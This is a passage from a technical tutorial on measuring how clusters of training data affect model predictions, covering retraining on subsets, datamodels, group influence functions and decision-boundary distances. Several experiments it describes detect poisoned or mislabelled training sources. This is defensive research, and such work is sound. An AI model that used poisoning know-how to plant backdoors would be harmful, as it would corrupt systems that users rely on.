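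A cluster's overall average effect can't distinguish the second case from the third, so an auditor looking for unequal treatment should compare the effect across groups of test examples. The comparison doesn't establish that the treatment is unfair, because the simulated loans did differ by country and an accurate model would also show the pattern.

To test whether the method reveals erroneous data, the researchers changed the recorded number of bicycle rentals on two days and grouped the training days by temperature. Training on the group with the two false records increased the squared error on the affected days and decreased it on 14 unaffected days. Measuring only the average error over all the days could have hidden the fault, because the group usually reduced the error. This was an easy test, because the model predicted each day from its single nearest neighbour and the test days were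 the same as the training days, but with the correct values.

The same rental data show that a cluster can affect predictions for inputs far away from it. In a linear regression, data from the hottest days raised the predictions for cool days by making the fitted line less steep. In a nearest-neighbour model, data from hot days raised the predictions for hot days instead.

A more practical experiment used Shapley values to choose training data for predicting the bending forces on a ship. Brandsæter and Glad divided simulated data into 33 sea states, defined by the height and period of the waves. They drew 10,000 training examples, taking more from the sea states that had contributed most to accurate predictions of extreme forces. This reduced the mean squared error on extreme cases by an average of 26% for a random forest and 33% for a nearest-neighbour model over 100 repetitions, compared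 with drawing equally from all sea states.

### Regression on random subsets

Each run in leave-cluster-out retraining provides information about only one cluster. Training each model on a random half of the clusters provides information about all of them in every run. For 20 clusters, 210 leave-cluster-out runs give 10 models per condition and a standard error of 0.45σ. With 210 random halves, each cluster is present in about 105 runs and absent from about 105, which gives a standard error of about 0.14σ. The error is somewhat larger in practice because the other clusters also vary between runs. Scores from random halves measure a cluster's effect in a training set half the usual size.

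Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, build a method on this idea. They had poisoned some CIFAR-10 training pictures to make a model misclassify certain test pictures. When they removed up to half of the training data at random, the model's score for the wrong class did not change. Any single example's leave-one-out effect was therefore close to zero, and the poison's effect showed only in smaller training sets. Their procedure, applied to clusters, is as follows:

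1. Draw a probability p at random from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
2. Include each cluster with probability p, train a model and record the target.
3. Repeat this for many random subsets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the target from which clusters were present, scaled to allow for the different values of p.

The coefficients estimate each cluster's average marginal effect, which is the expected change in the target when the cluster is added to a random subset of the others. In the three-cluster example, A adds 30 points only if B is absent, which has probability 1 − p, so the effect of A is 30(1 − p). This is 24 points at p = 0.2 and 6 points at p = 0.8, and the average over the four probabilities is 15. As p approaches 1, the effect falls to the leave-cluster-out score of 0. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average marginal effect is exactly the Shapley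 value.

When only a few of thousands of clusters matter, LASSO, a penalised regression that sets most coefficients to zero, reduces the number of retraining runs. If j out of K clusters matter, the number of runs it needs is proportional to j log K. Lin and colleagues tested this on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters by 3,578 writers, treating each writer's images as one cluster. Ten writers' images had wrong labels. With about 1,900 models, the method flagged only writers from these ten, and it found 79% of them on average. Leave-cluster-out retraining would have taken 3,579 runs for a single seed.

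The method also works for nested groups, such as users within time periods. Each run includes a random set of periods and a random set of users within them. A first regression finds the important periods, and a second uses the same trained models to look for users within those periods. On Amazon reviews by 300,000 users in 300 periods, about 1,500 models were enough to find 60% of the poisoned sources with almost no false alarms. With the same number of models, a regression without the hierarchy found none.

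To limit false alarms, Lin and colleagues give every source a knockoff, a dummy variable that is drawn with the same probability but has no effect on the training data. Any coefficient the knockoff receives is due to chance. They set negative coefficients to zero, then score each source by its coefficient minus its knockoff's. Chance alone makes this difference negative about as often as positive, so if 20 sources score above some threshold and 2 score below minus that threshold, roughly 2 of the 20 are false discoveries.

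The formal guarantee gives less protection when there are few discoveries. For a limit of 10%, it adds 10 to the number of flagged clusters before calculating the false share. An auditor who always flagged one cluster, and was always wrong, would have a false share of 1/11, or about 9%, which is within the limit. In an audit with a few dozen clusters, repeating the experiment with new subsets and seeds is safer.

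### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues use a similar regression to predict what a model would do if trained on any subset of the data. For each test example, they fit a linear function called a datamodel, which has one weight per training example. Its prediction for a subset is the sum of the weights of the examples in it. An auditor can score a cluster by adding up its members' weights, so the same training runs can be reused for any way of dividing the data into clusters.

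*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds on one GPU, so a machine with eight could train them all in about a week. The paper then removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training pictures, chosen by influence, similarity or the datamodel's weights, and compared the predicted change in the margin with the actual change after retraining. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. This is strong evidence for scoring groups, although the wide range of group sizes probably accounts for some of the correlation.

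ICLR Blogposts' *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* points out that the near-perfect fit on new random subsets, the main test, used margins averaged over 100 models per subset. Without this averaging, the relationship looks much less linear. More runs improve the regression, and *DsDm* (2024) notes that with enough runs it recovers the best linear weights.

The best linear weights can still be wrong about redundant clusters. In the three-cluster example, a regression on subsets that include each cluster half the time gives A and B a weight of 15 each. It correctly predicts a loss of 30 points if both are removed, but it predicts a loss of 15 if only A is removed, when the true loss is 0. If each cluster is included 75% of the time, the weights fall to 7.5. The predicted loss is then closer to the truth for removing A alone, but only 15 for removing both. Ilyas and colleagues likewise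 found that the best subset size depended on the kind of removal they wanted to predict.

### Imitating retraining inside the model

For large language models, even a few hundred training runs are out of reach. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, try to imitate the effect of training on different subsets by changing a trained model's activations, or internal representations. Their method keeps the model's weights fixed. For each random subset i of the training data, it learns a small correction to the model's output:

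corrected logits = original logits + B(h)·aᵢ.

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, B is a small network shared by all subsets, and aᵢ is a matrix specific to subset i. Training pushes each correction to improve the model's predictions on its subset and leave other predictions unchanged. It also pushes the effects of different subsets to be additive. For a new test text, the auditor applies each correction in turn, records how much the loss changes, and uses LASSO to work out which training examples explain the changes.

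Dagli and colleagues describe the corrections as fitted to the results of actual retraining, but the training objective they give uses no retrained models. The evidence that the corrections match real retraining therefore has to come from their validation. They compared predicted and actual outcomes using 256 subsets of the pre-training data and 500 test texts, for models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The average rank correlation was 0.16 to 0.18. The best competing method reached 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models and was too slow for the largest, where STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one GPU.

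STRIDE did best in this comparison, but its correlation of 0.17 is too weak for an auditor to rely on it to predict the effect of removing a particular cluster. On four fine-tuning datasets it scored between 0.16 and 0.40, and a competing method, AirRep, did better on two of them. In another test, Dagli and colleagues trained the pre-trained models further on either the highest-scoring examples or random ones. The effects of the two differed in the expected direction in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the difference was very small.

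The method also assumes that few training examples matter for each prediction. In pre-training, LASSO selected about 55 examples per test text, though its penalty favours short lists. In fine-tuning it selected about a third of the data or more, so the proof that the method can recover the right examples doesn't apply there. STRIDE scores single examples and assumes that their effects add up, so it would have the same trouble with A and B as a datamodel. One could learn a correction for each cluster, but Dagli and colleagues don't test this.

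### When retraining is affordable

The table compares the number of training runs for K clusters. The last column assumes K = 20 and, for LASSO, that three clusters matter.

| Method | Training runs | Runs for 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-cluster-out, s seeds | (K + 1)s | 210 with 10 seeds |
| Exact Shapley values, one seed | 2ᴷ − 1 | 1,048,575 |
| Sampled Shapley values, M orders | up to MK | up to 5,000 with 250 orders |
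| Average marginal effect with LASSO | proportional to j log K | about 210, using the same constant as for EMNIST |
| Datamodel with one weight per cluster | several times K | about 100 to 200 |
| STRIDE | none after the original training | none, but the corrections have to be learned |

The auditor can evaluate every trained model on any number of test examples, so adding targets takes almost no extra compute. At 17 seconds per run, 210 runs take about an hour on one GPU and 5,000 take about a day. Retraining is therefore practical for most tabular models and small image classifiers. If a single run takes a day, 210 runs would take seven months on the same GPU.

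Lin and colleagues save time by starting each run from the fully trained model and fine-tuning it on the subset. This let them run their largest experiments, in which they recovered 65% to 97% of the poisoned sources. But the starting model has already learned from the data the auditor wants to remove, and brief fine-tuning may not undo this, so the measured impact could be too small.

When a model takes a lot of compute to retrain, the auditor can score all the clusters with influence estimates and retrain only for the most suspicious ones. Testing three clusters with five seeds takes 20 runs, including five on the full data. This shortlist can miss redundant clusters, because the estimate for each one alone may be small. It is therefore worth doing five more runs with a merged group of similar clusters removed.

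## Estimating a cluster's impact without retraining

The influence formula for a single example extends directly to a cluster. But removing a cluster usually moves the parameters much further than removing one example, and the formula becomes less accurate the further they move.

### Adding up the members' influences

Let C be a cluster with |C| members, and let G be the sum of their gradients at the trained parameters θ̂. After the auditor removes the cluster, training minimises

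R(θ) − (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

where the sum runs over the members of C. The same steps as for a single example give Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹G for the change in the parameters. The estimated change in the target is

(1/n) ∇fᵀH⁻¹G = Σ (1/n) ∇fᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

Each term on the right is one member's influence, so the estimate for the cluster, called first-order group influence, is the sum of its members' influences.

The derivation for a single example dropped a remainder of order Δ/n. For a cluster, the remainder can be |C| times as large, or roughly Δ times the removed share of the data. The remainder is negligible for one image out of 50,000, but not for a tenth of the training set. It can also matter for a small cluster that provides most of the evidence about some feature.

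The slow part of the computation is solving a system of equations with H. An auditor with a single target only has to solve one such system, to get H⁻¹∇f, and can then score each example by taking the dot product of that vector with the example's gradient. After that, scoring the clusters in a new partition only requires adding up their examples' scores.

A cluster's positive and negative influences can cancel when they are summed. Suppose a cluster contains 100 images, half of them mislabelled. Removing any one correctly labelled image would raise the test loss by 0.003, and removing any one mislabelled image would lower it by 0.003. The estimate for the cluster is 50 × 0.003 − 50 × 0.003 = 0, the same as for 100 images that have no effect. An auditor who ranks clusters by their totals would drop this one from the shortlist, although removing only the mislabelled half should lower the loss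 by 0.15. An auditor can detect this cancellation by recording each cluster's positive and negative influences as separate totals, here 0.15 and −0.15.

The total of zero may still be a correct prediction for the whole cluster. If the members' gradients cancel in every direction, G is zero and θ̂ still satisfies the zero-slope condition after the removal, so a model with a convex loss doesn't change. If the gradients cancel only in the direction that matters for the target, the parameters move, and the target can change by an amount the linear formula leaves out.

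### Comparing the sum with retraining

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared first-order estimates with retraining on five datasets. The models were binary or multi-class logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights. They predicted hospital readmissions, spam, handwritten digits, relations between chemicals and diseases, and whether a photograph shows a dog or a fish (the Dogfish data).

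The experiments included groups chosen to make the approximation fail because removing them should change the model a lot. Some groups shared a feature value, came from clustering the features or gradients, or consisted of examples with large positive or negative influence on a test example. Others were random, drawn from one class or from all the data. Each dataset had 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data.

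The estimates ranked the groups much as retraining did, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 means the order is identical). The predicted effects usually had the right sign but were too small, often by a wide margin.

The exception was groups whose removal lowers the loss on a test example. The logistic loss curves upward, so a straight-line approximation understates a rise and exaggerates a fall. In the earlier example of fitting a mean to five values, the formula predicted that the test loss would fall by 1, but it actually fell by 0.47. The formula can therefore overstate the harm a cluster does.

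The high correlations are probably due in part to the range of group sizes, since the largest groups had 100 times as many members as the smallest. An audit with clusters of similar size would lack this advantage. Koh and colleagues also found that the correlation rose with the strength of the penalty. They could prove how the estimate relates to the effect only in special cases, such as removing several copies of one example, and they constructed counterexamples for others.

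The estimates have also been applied to groups that arise in practice. In a dataset on chemicals and diseases, each group was the set of examples labelled by one labelling function, a rule that labels examples automatically. A function's influence correlated with the number of examples it labelled but not with its accuracy. In a language task labelled by crowdworkers, a worker's influence was unrelated to how many examples they contributed. Group size is therefore a useful baseline for an auditor, but it doesn't always predict influence.

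### Subtracting the removed curvature

Most of the error in the parameter change comes from using the wrong Hessian. H includes the curvature of the losses that the auditor removes. Without them, the curvature at θ̂ is H − (1/n) Σ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on member i, and the slope there is −G/n. Newton's method replaces the new training objective by the quadratic function with this slope and curvature, and moves to its minimum:

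Δ = (1/n) (H − (1/n) Σ Hᵢ)⁻¹ G.

The Newton step subtracts the removed examples' contribution from H, so it is usually longer than the first-order step. When fitting a mean to five values, H is 1 and each value contributes 1/5 of it. Removing the value 10 reduces H to 0.8, so the Newton step is −1/0.8 = −1.25, which is the true change, while the first-order step is −1. The Newton step is exact for every quadratic loss.

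For other losses, Koh and colleagues bound the Newton step's error. The bound grows with the square of the group's size and shrinks with the cube of the curvature in the flattest direction, including the penalty. If the penalty grows in step with the data, doubling the share of the data removed quadruples the bound. In their experiments, the Newton step came close to the actual effect, with somewhat more error on the hospital data.

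The disadvantage of this method is that it requires a separate matrix for each cluster. For a logistic regression with 2,000 features, each matrix has 4 million entries, and an ordinary computer can solve the equations for 20 clusters in seconds. For a network with 11 million parameters, each matrix would have about 120 trillion entries.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a cheaper correction. As Choi and colleagues describe it, the method computes a Newton step for each member separately and adds up the steps. In a linear model with one output, an example's Hessian has the form c·xxᵀ, where c is the curvature factor. A standard matrix identity then reduces the Newton step for one example to its first-order step divided by 1 − t, with

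t = (c/n) xᵀH⁻¹x.

Statisticians call t the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when the example supplies most of the curvature in its own direction. The leverages of all training examples add up to at most the number of parameters. The hospital data have 127 features and 20,000 patients, so the average leverage is below 1% and rescaling changes little. When a model has as many parameters as examples, leverages can be close to 1, and a leverage of 0.9 makes the step ten times as long. This fits Rubinstein and Hopkins's finding that ordinary influence functions often underestimate the effect of removals in such high-dimensional models, even in logistic regression. On a range of real datasets, their rescaled version was considerably more accurate and took little extra computation. They also constructed poisoned training data that rescaled influence functions would detect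 but ordinary ones would miss.

Rescaling each member separately still ignores the overlap between members. If a cluster consists of 50 identical examples, each with a leverage of 0.01, the Newton step for the whole cluster is the first-order step divided by 1 − 50 × 0.01, so it is twice as long. Rescaling the members separately lengthens the first-order step by only 1%.

The earlier case of two identical training examples shows the same thing. The weight w is 2.13 with both in the training set and falls to 0 when the auditor removes both.

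| Method | Predicted w after removing both | Rise in the test loss at that w |
|---|---|---|
| First-order step | 1.39 | 0.109 |
| Rescaled steps, added up | 1.04 | 0.191 |
| Newton step for the pair | 0 | 0.581 |
| Retraining | 0 | 0.581 |

The Newton step is exact here because only the quadratic penalty is left after the removal. The usual first-order estimate, 0.078, is even lower than the 0.109 in the table because it also approximates the loss with a straight line.

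According to Choi and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up analysis by Rubinstein and Hopkins identifies conditions under which a Newton step is much more accurate than an influence function. The analysis covers convex training problems, so its results are not guaranteed to hold for neural networks.

### A term for every pair of examples

The Newton step corrects the change in the parameters. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* leaves this change as it is and corrects the other approximation, the one that treats the target as a linear function of the parameters. It adds the next term of the target's expansion. With uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ for each member and u for the sum of these, the estimate becomes

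(1/n) ∇fᵀu + (1/2n²) uᵀH_f u,

where H_f is the Hessian of the target. Multiplying out the second term gives a contribution uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ for every pair of members, and one for each member paired with itself. The first-order sum has no such terms and so can't represent an interaction.

In logistic regression, a pair's contribution is the product of the two prediction errors (predicted probability minus label) and a measure of how similar the inputs are. Two similar examples with the same label are redundant. Their errors have the same sign, so their contribution is positive, and removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. Two similar examples with different labels have a negative contribution, because each is most useful when the other is present on the opposite side of the boundary. The product of the errors has a magnitude of 0.25 for two examples on the boundary,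 but about 0.0003 for two with a margin of 4. The correction is therefore small for a cluster on a plateau, and these estimates can badly underestimate the effect of removing it.

Basu, You and Feizi had already proposed a second-order estimate for groups in 2020. They expanded the parameters to second order instead of the target, so their correction has no comparable term for each pair. Fitting a mean to five values shows why this choice matters. In this example, the true change in the test loss is −0.47.

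| Correction | Change in the mean | Predicted change in the test loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Parameters to second order | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Target to second order | −1 | −0.50 |
| Both | −1.2 | −0.48 |

Correcting only the parameters improves the estimate of the mean but worsens the estimate of the loss. For the two identical examples, by contrast, correcting the target raises the estimate only from 0.078 to 0.104, far below the true 0.581, because most of that error comes from the parameters.

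*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* compares the estimates with the results of retraining from scratch on six combinations of data and model, from logistic regression on MNIST to ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Each combination has 50 groups of 400 training examples (100 for one small dataset). Each group contains a random example and the examples for which the model gives the most similar outputs. A group's impact is measured on the average test loss.

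First-order influence correlated strongly with the results of retraining on MNIST, but hardly at all on the harder combinations. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest rank correlation in all six combinations, with a gain of up to 0.67. The correction by Basu and colleagues was unstable, and adding it to the pairwise term either changed the result little or made it much worse. The paper suggests that a network's trained parameters need not change smoothly as the auditor reduces a group's weight, which makes a higher-order expansion of them unreliable.

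These results are much less favourable to the first-order sum than those of Koh and colleagues, probably in large part because the experiments were designed differently. All the groups in a comparison had the same size, most of the models were neural networks, and the target was an average over the whole test set. Training already makes the average loss nearly flat in the parameters, so the first-order term may have been close to zero. If an auditor targets the loss on a small group of misclassified examples, the slope is probably steeper and the pairwise term less important. The paper also describes only one retrained model per group, so random differences between training runs may have lowered all the correlations.

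The paper also uses the correction to choose training data, where redundancy is clearly harmful. It selects 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, and tests the fine-tuned model on seven tasks. Selecting the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, worse than random selection (63.0). Accounting for the pairwise terms raised the average to 66.9.

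### Why estimates are fragile in deep networks

The influence formula is valid only if the Hessian H has positive curvature in every direction, but the Hessian of a deep network usually has directions with zero or negative curvature. In a direction with curvature c, H⁻¹ multiplies the gradient by 1/c, so a few nearly flat directions can dominate the estimate for a whole cluster.

Auditors usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the network's second derivatives and therefore never has negative curvature. They then apply damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, a direction with curvature 0.0001 is scaled by a factor of about 99 instead of 10,000, so λ largely determines how much the flat directions count.

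How the auditor solves the equations can have a similar effect. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a common iterative method may need thousands of steps, and that stopping early adds unwanted damping. For example, if the largest curvature is 1 and the step size is 1, then after 100 steps the factor for a direction with curvature 0.0001 has reached about 99.5, almost the same as if the auditor had chosen λ = 0.01.

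Many auditors also save time by computing the Hessian from a small random sample of the training data. In *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report that the resulting estimates vary greatly from sample to sample, and propose using features and logits to choose a representative sample. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian influence functions, which avoid inverting the Hessian.

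An auditor can test how stable the scores are by repeating the scoring with λ ten times larger and ten times smaller, with a different sample for estimating the Hessian, and with a model trained from a new seed. If the top clusters change, their order is weak evidence about the data. Even if they stay the same, the estimates could all share the same error.

### One centroid or several

Choi and colleagues show geometrically that the first-order sum leaves out how much the effects of a group's members differ. For each member, they compute the parameters that would result if all |C| members had that member's gradient, θ̂ + (|C|/n)H⁻¹gᵢ. This gives one point per member, and the first-order estimate for the group is the average of these points. The average can be the same whether the points lie close together or far apart in opposite directions.

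Choi and colleagues calculate the spread using the same disagreement measure that helps an auditor decide which clusters to split. They compared it with the squared error of the first-order estimate. For random groups of 1% of the training data, the median rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for logistic regression on Dogfish, 0.70 for a small network on MNIST and 0.53 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For groups of 50%, it was below 0.15 in all three cases. The spread can therefore help flag inaccurate estimates for small clusters, but not for very large ones.

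To improve the estimate, one can split the group into two parts by clustering its gradients. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the first-order parameter changes for the two parts. The ordinary estimate is Δ₁ + Δ₂, and the new one is α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂. The weights α₁ and α₂ minimise a quadratic approximation that subtracts the removed examples' curvature, as the Newton step does. Once Δ₁ and Δ₂ are known, finding the weights requires solving only two equations in two unknowns. One can also keep the group whole and rescale its first-order change by a single weight.

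The table gives the median R² between predicted and reference changes in the loss on single test examples. R² is 1 only when the predictions are exactly right, so unlike a rank correlation, it also penalises errors in size.

| Data and share removed | First-order sum | One weight | Two weights | Unrestricted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfish, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| MNIST, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
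| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | not reported |

On Dogfish, splitting the group in two improved the estimate more than rescaling the whole group with a single weight did, but on CIFAR-10 most of the gain came from the single weight. The best results came from the unrestricted step, which searches over all parameters, not only combinations of Δ₁ and Δ₂. An auditor who can run this step does not need the two-part version.

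The two parts can be very unequal in size. One group of 6,000 MNIST images split into 5,997 and 3, and the two parts had opposite effects on several digits. Across all 100 MNIST groups, leaving out the smaller part reduced the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636. A few unusual examples can evidently account for much of a cluster's influence, so it is worth examining the most influential members individually.

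The reference for all these figures was not retraining but the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the trained model and minimises

(1/n) Σ D(new output, old output) − (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θ̂|².

The first sum runs over all training examples and the second over the removed group. D is a Bregman divergence, which is zero when the new output equals the old one and grows as they move apart. Minimising the expression therefore raises the loss on the removed examples while keeping the parameters and the outputs on the training data close to the original model's. A retrained model starts from new random weights and learns from the labels of the remaining data, so it can end up with quite different parameters. The response function describes what happens near the existing model, without noise from random seeds.

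Choi and colleagues note that, in earlier work, practical influence estimates for neural networks came closer to this reference than to retraining. It is also an easier test. The penalty that held the parameters in place was 50 times as strong as the training penalty on Dogfish, and about 1,000 times as strong on MNIST. A stronger penalty makes the parameters move less, and small changes are easier to approximate. The groups were also all random, whereas an audit uses groups of related examples, and removing those tends to move the parameters further. An R² of 0.975 in these tests therefore doesn't show how well the same estimate would predict the effect of removing a cluster and retraining.

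### Reusing solutions for many subsets

In *Clustered Influence Functions*, Badó and Fenech (2026) aim to make it faster, not more accurate, to estimate the parameter change for many different subsets of the training data, as in cross-validation. The standard method solves a new system of equations for each subset. Badó and Fenech instead cluster the training examples by their gradients, solve the equations once for each cluster's average gradient, and store the solutions. For a new subset, they count how many of its members come from each cluster, multiply each stored solution by its cluster's count, and add the results. They report that each further subset takes milliseconds.

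They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 150 subsets.

| Network | Separate solutions | Stored solutions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 32.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | 63.3 hours | 5.4 hours | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 75.0 hours | 5.4 hours | 0.75 |

For ResNet-18, the correlation rose to 0.94 with 50 clusters, though this probably took longer than 5.4 hours. At 75 hours for 150 subsets, each solution takes half an hour, so 11 solutions would take about 5.4 hours and 50 would take about 25.

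Their conference slides do not specify what the fast estimates were compared with to get these correlations. But the stated goal is to reproduce the damped Gauss–Newton estimate, and the error bound measures the distance from that estimate. The correlations therefore most likely compare the fast estimates with the slow ones. They are not evidence that either agrees with the results of retraining.

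The bound has two parts, one for the spread of the gradients within each cluster and one for the inaccuracy of the solutions. The first part is zero for a subset of whole clusters, because a cluster's average gradient times its number of members equals the sum of its gradients. It matters when a subset contains only part of a cluster. For example, if half of a cluster's gradients are +3 and half are −3, the average is 0, so the method predicts no effect for a subset that contains only the positive half.

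An auditor with one target can compute H⁻¹∇f once and use it to score any number of subsets, without stored solutions. Storing solutions is useful when there are many subsets and many targets, such as when the auditor wants to know how each of 150 subsets affects each of 10,000 test examples.

### Choosing an estimator and calibrating it

For logistic regression and other small convex models, the best choice is usually to take a Newton step for each cluster and recompute the target at the new parameters. This corrects both approximations and takes little time for a few dozen clusters. If the auditor also wants scores for thousands of single examples, rescaled influence is a good compromise.

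When retraining a network for every cluster would take too long, an auditor can reasonably start with the damped first-order sum and separate positive and negative totals for each cluster. Adding the pairwise term takes little extra computation once the parameter changes are available, and it is most likely to help when the target is an average over many test examples. If the effects of a cluster's members conflict strongly, the auditor can split the cluster or give its parts separate weights.

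Since the sizes of the estimates are unreliable, the auditor should compare some of them with retraining before using them. The following procedure is a suggestion, not an established method:

1. Sort the clusters by their estimates and divide them into three bands: clearly positive, near zero and clearly negative.
2. Draw a few clusters at random from each band. Taking only the highest scores would favour clusters whose estimates are too high by chance.
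3. Retrain without each of these clusters, using several seeds, and measure its impact.
4. Compare the measured impacts with the estimates, and also with cluster size as a baseline.

If the measured impacts are roughly proportional to the estimates, the auditor can correct the remaining estimates with a multiplier. Suppose four clusters have estimates of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 and measured impacts of 0.05, 0.09, 0.21 and 0.38. The best-fitting multiplier is 1.94, so a cluster with an estimate of 0.14 probably has an impact of about 0.27. When impact is measured as a change in loss, positive and negative estimates need separate multipliers, because the formula tends to understate rises and may exaggerate falls.

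Clusters with estimated impacts near zero are the most important to check. If one of them turns out to have an impact of 0.30, multiplying the estimates by a constant can't correct the ranking, and the auditor has to retrain more clusters or choose another estimator. If one in ten of these clusters has a large impact, testing two gives only a 19% chance of finding at least one, and testing ten gives a 65% chance.

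Testing eight clusters with five seeds takes 45 training runs. Eight points are enough to estimate a rough multiplier but not to judge the ranking precisely. Even a rank correlation of 0.7 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

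## Measuring how far a cluster lies from the decision boundary

After scoring the clusters, the auditor measures how close the high-scoring ones lie to the decision boundary. This involves measuring the distance to the boundary for each member of a cluster, or for a sample of members, and then summarising the distances. These measurements don't establish whether nearness to the boundary predicts a cluster's impact.

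### Why confidence is not distance

The model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class, is an unreliable substitute for distance because, like the margin, it doesn't reflect how steeply the scores change with the input.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained two networks on MNIST and calculated how far each training image lay from the boundary. Of the images a network misclassified, more than 73% were classified with at least 80% confidence, but almost all lay close to the boundary. One network classified a handwritten 8 as a 3 with 98% confidence. The image was only 0.16 from the boundary between 3 and 8, and the next closest class, 5, was 0.56 away.

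The same pattern appeared in a small network that classified breast tumours as benign or malignant. All its mistakes on the test set had a confidence of at least 97.4%. Their average distance from the boundary was 0.022, compared with 0.103 for correct classifications. With 94.7% accuracy on about 114 test cases, the network made only six mistakes, so the MNIST result is stronger evidence.

Confidence and margin can still be useful for ranking inputs. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one farther from the boundary also has the larger margin. It uses Kendall's rank correlation to measure how nearly this holds. The correlation is 1 if distance and margin always agree on the order and −1 if they always disagree. A value of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of pairs. An auditor can calculate accurate distances for a few hundred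 inputs and, if the correlation is high, rank the rest by margin.

### Dividing the gap by its slope

The simplest estimate of boundary distance uses the gradient of the logits with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. If the model assigns input x to class i, its distance from the boundary with class j is roughly

d ≈ (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖,

where f stands for the logits. The denominator is the fastest rate at which the gap can close. A gap of 3 gives a distance of 0.5 if this rate is 6, and a distance of 6 if it is 0.5.

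With more than two classes, the auditor calculates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and takes the smallest. The closest rival isn't always the one with the second-highest score. If the runner-up's score trails by 3 and the gap closes by 0.5 per unit of distance, its boundary is 6 units away. If another class trails by 4 but its gap closes by 8 per unit, its boundary is only 0.5 units away.

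The formula measures Euclidean distance. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives versions for other metrics. For example, dividing the gap by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries measures distance by the largest change in any single pixel.

The estimate assumes that the gap keeps closing at the same rate all the way to the boundary. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives the term that this leaves out. Along a fixed direction, the exact distance is

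(gap + r) / (rate at which the gap closes at x),

where r is the difference between the true gap and its straight-line prediction at the boundary. The approximation is accurate only if r is small compared with the gap, and it can err either way. Suppose the gap stays at 3 for the first 0.2 units and then closes at a rate of 30. The boundary is 0.3 away, but the gradient at the start is zero, so the estimate is infinite.

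Using probabilities instead of logits causes a similar error. If a two-class model's logit margin is 4 and falls by 1 per unit of distance, the formula gives the correct distance of 4 when applied to logits. The corresponding probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018. Their gap of 0.964 initially shrinks by only 0.035 per unit, so the formula gives a distance of about 27.

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) tested the approximation on a network that distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10. For images closer than 0.01 to the boundary, the estimate was about half the distance found by direct search. For more distant images, it could be too small by a factor of 20 or more.

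Searching for the boundary along the gradient's direction worked much better. The distance found this way was on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest known boundary point. For 7% of the data, the search left the range of valid images before reaching the boundary. The network had smooth activation functions and used 200 numbers per image instead of the pixels, so the errors could be quite different in other models.

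DeepFool, a common method for fooling image classifiers, takes a linear step, recalculates the gradient and repeats until it reaches the boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses it to approximate the minimum distance to the boundary because finding the exact value is intractable for deep networks.

### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call any input on the decision boundary a flip point. To find the one closest to an input x, they solve an optimisation problem:

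minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to zᵢ(x̂) = zⱼ(x̂) and zᵢ(x̂) > zₖ(x̂) for every other class k.

Here z stands for the model's probabilities, i is the class the model assigns to x, and j is the rival class. With two classes, the only condition is that both probabilities equal one half. The auditor can add further conditions, such as requiring pixel values to stay in range or a person to have exactly one marital status.

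The optimisation problem is not convex, so the search may miss the closest flip point. But any flip point it finds is on the boundary, so the true distance can't be larger than the one reported. The linear formula doesn't guarantee this. In the study of ships and planes, several optimisation programs almost always found the same point, and for fewer than 5% of images some found a closer point than others. A search took less than a second per image on a 2017 laptop, and about five seconds for data with categorical features.

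In a constrained search, only some features may change. Suppose a gap of 3 shrinks by 4 for each unit of change in one feature and by 3 for each unit of change in another. The closest flip point is 0.6 away if both features can change, 0.75 if only the first can, and 1 if only the second can. If only one feature can change, the auditor can find the flip point by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval in which the model's answer changes.

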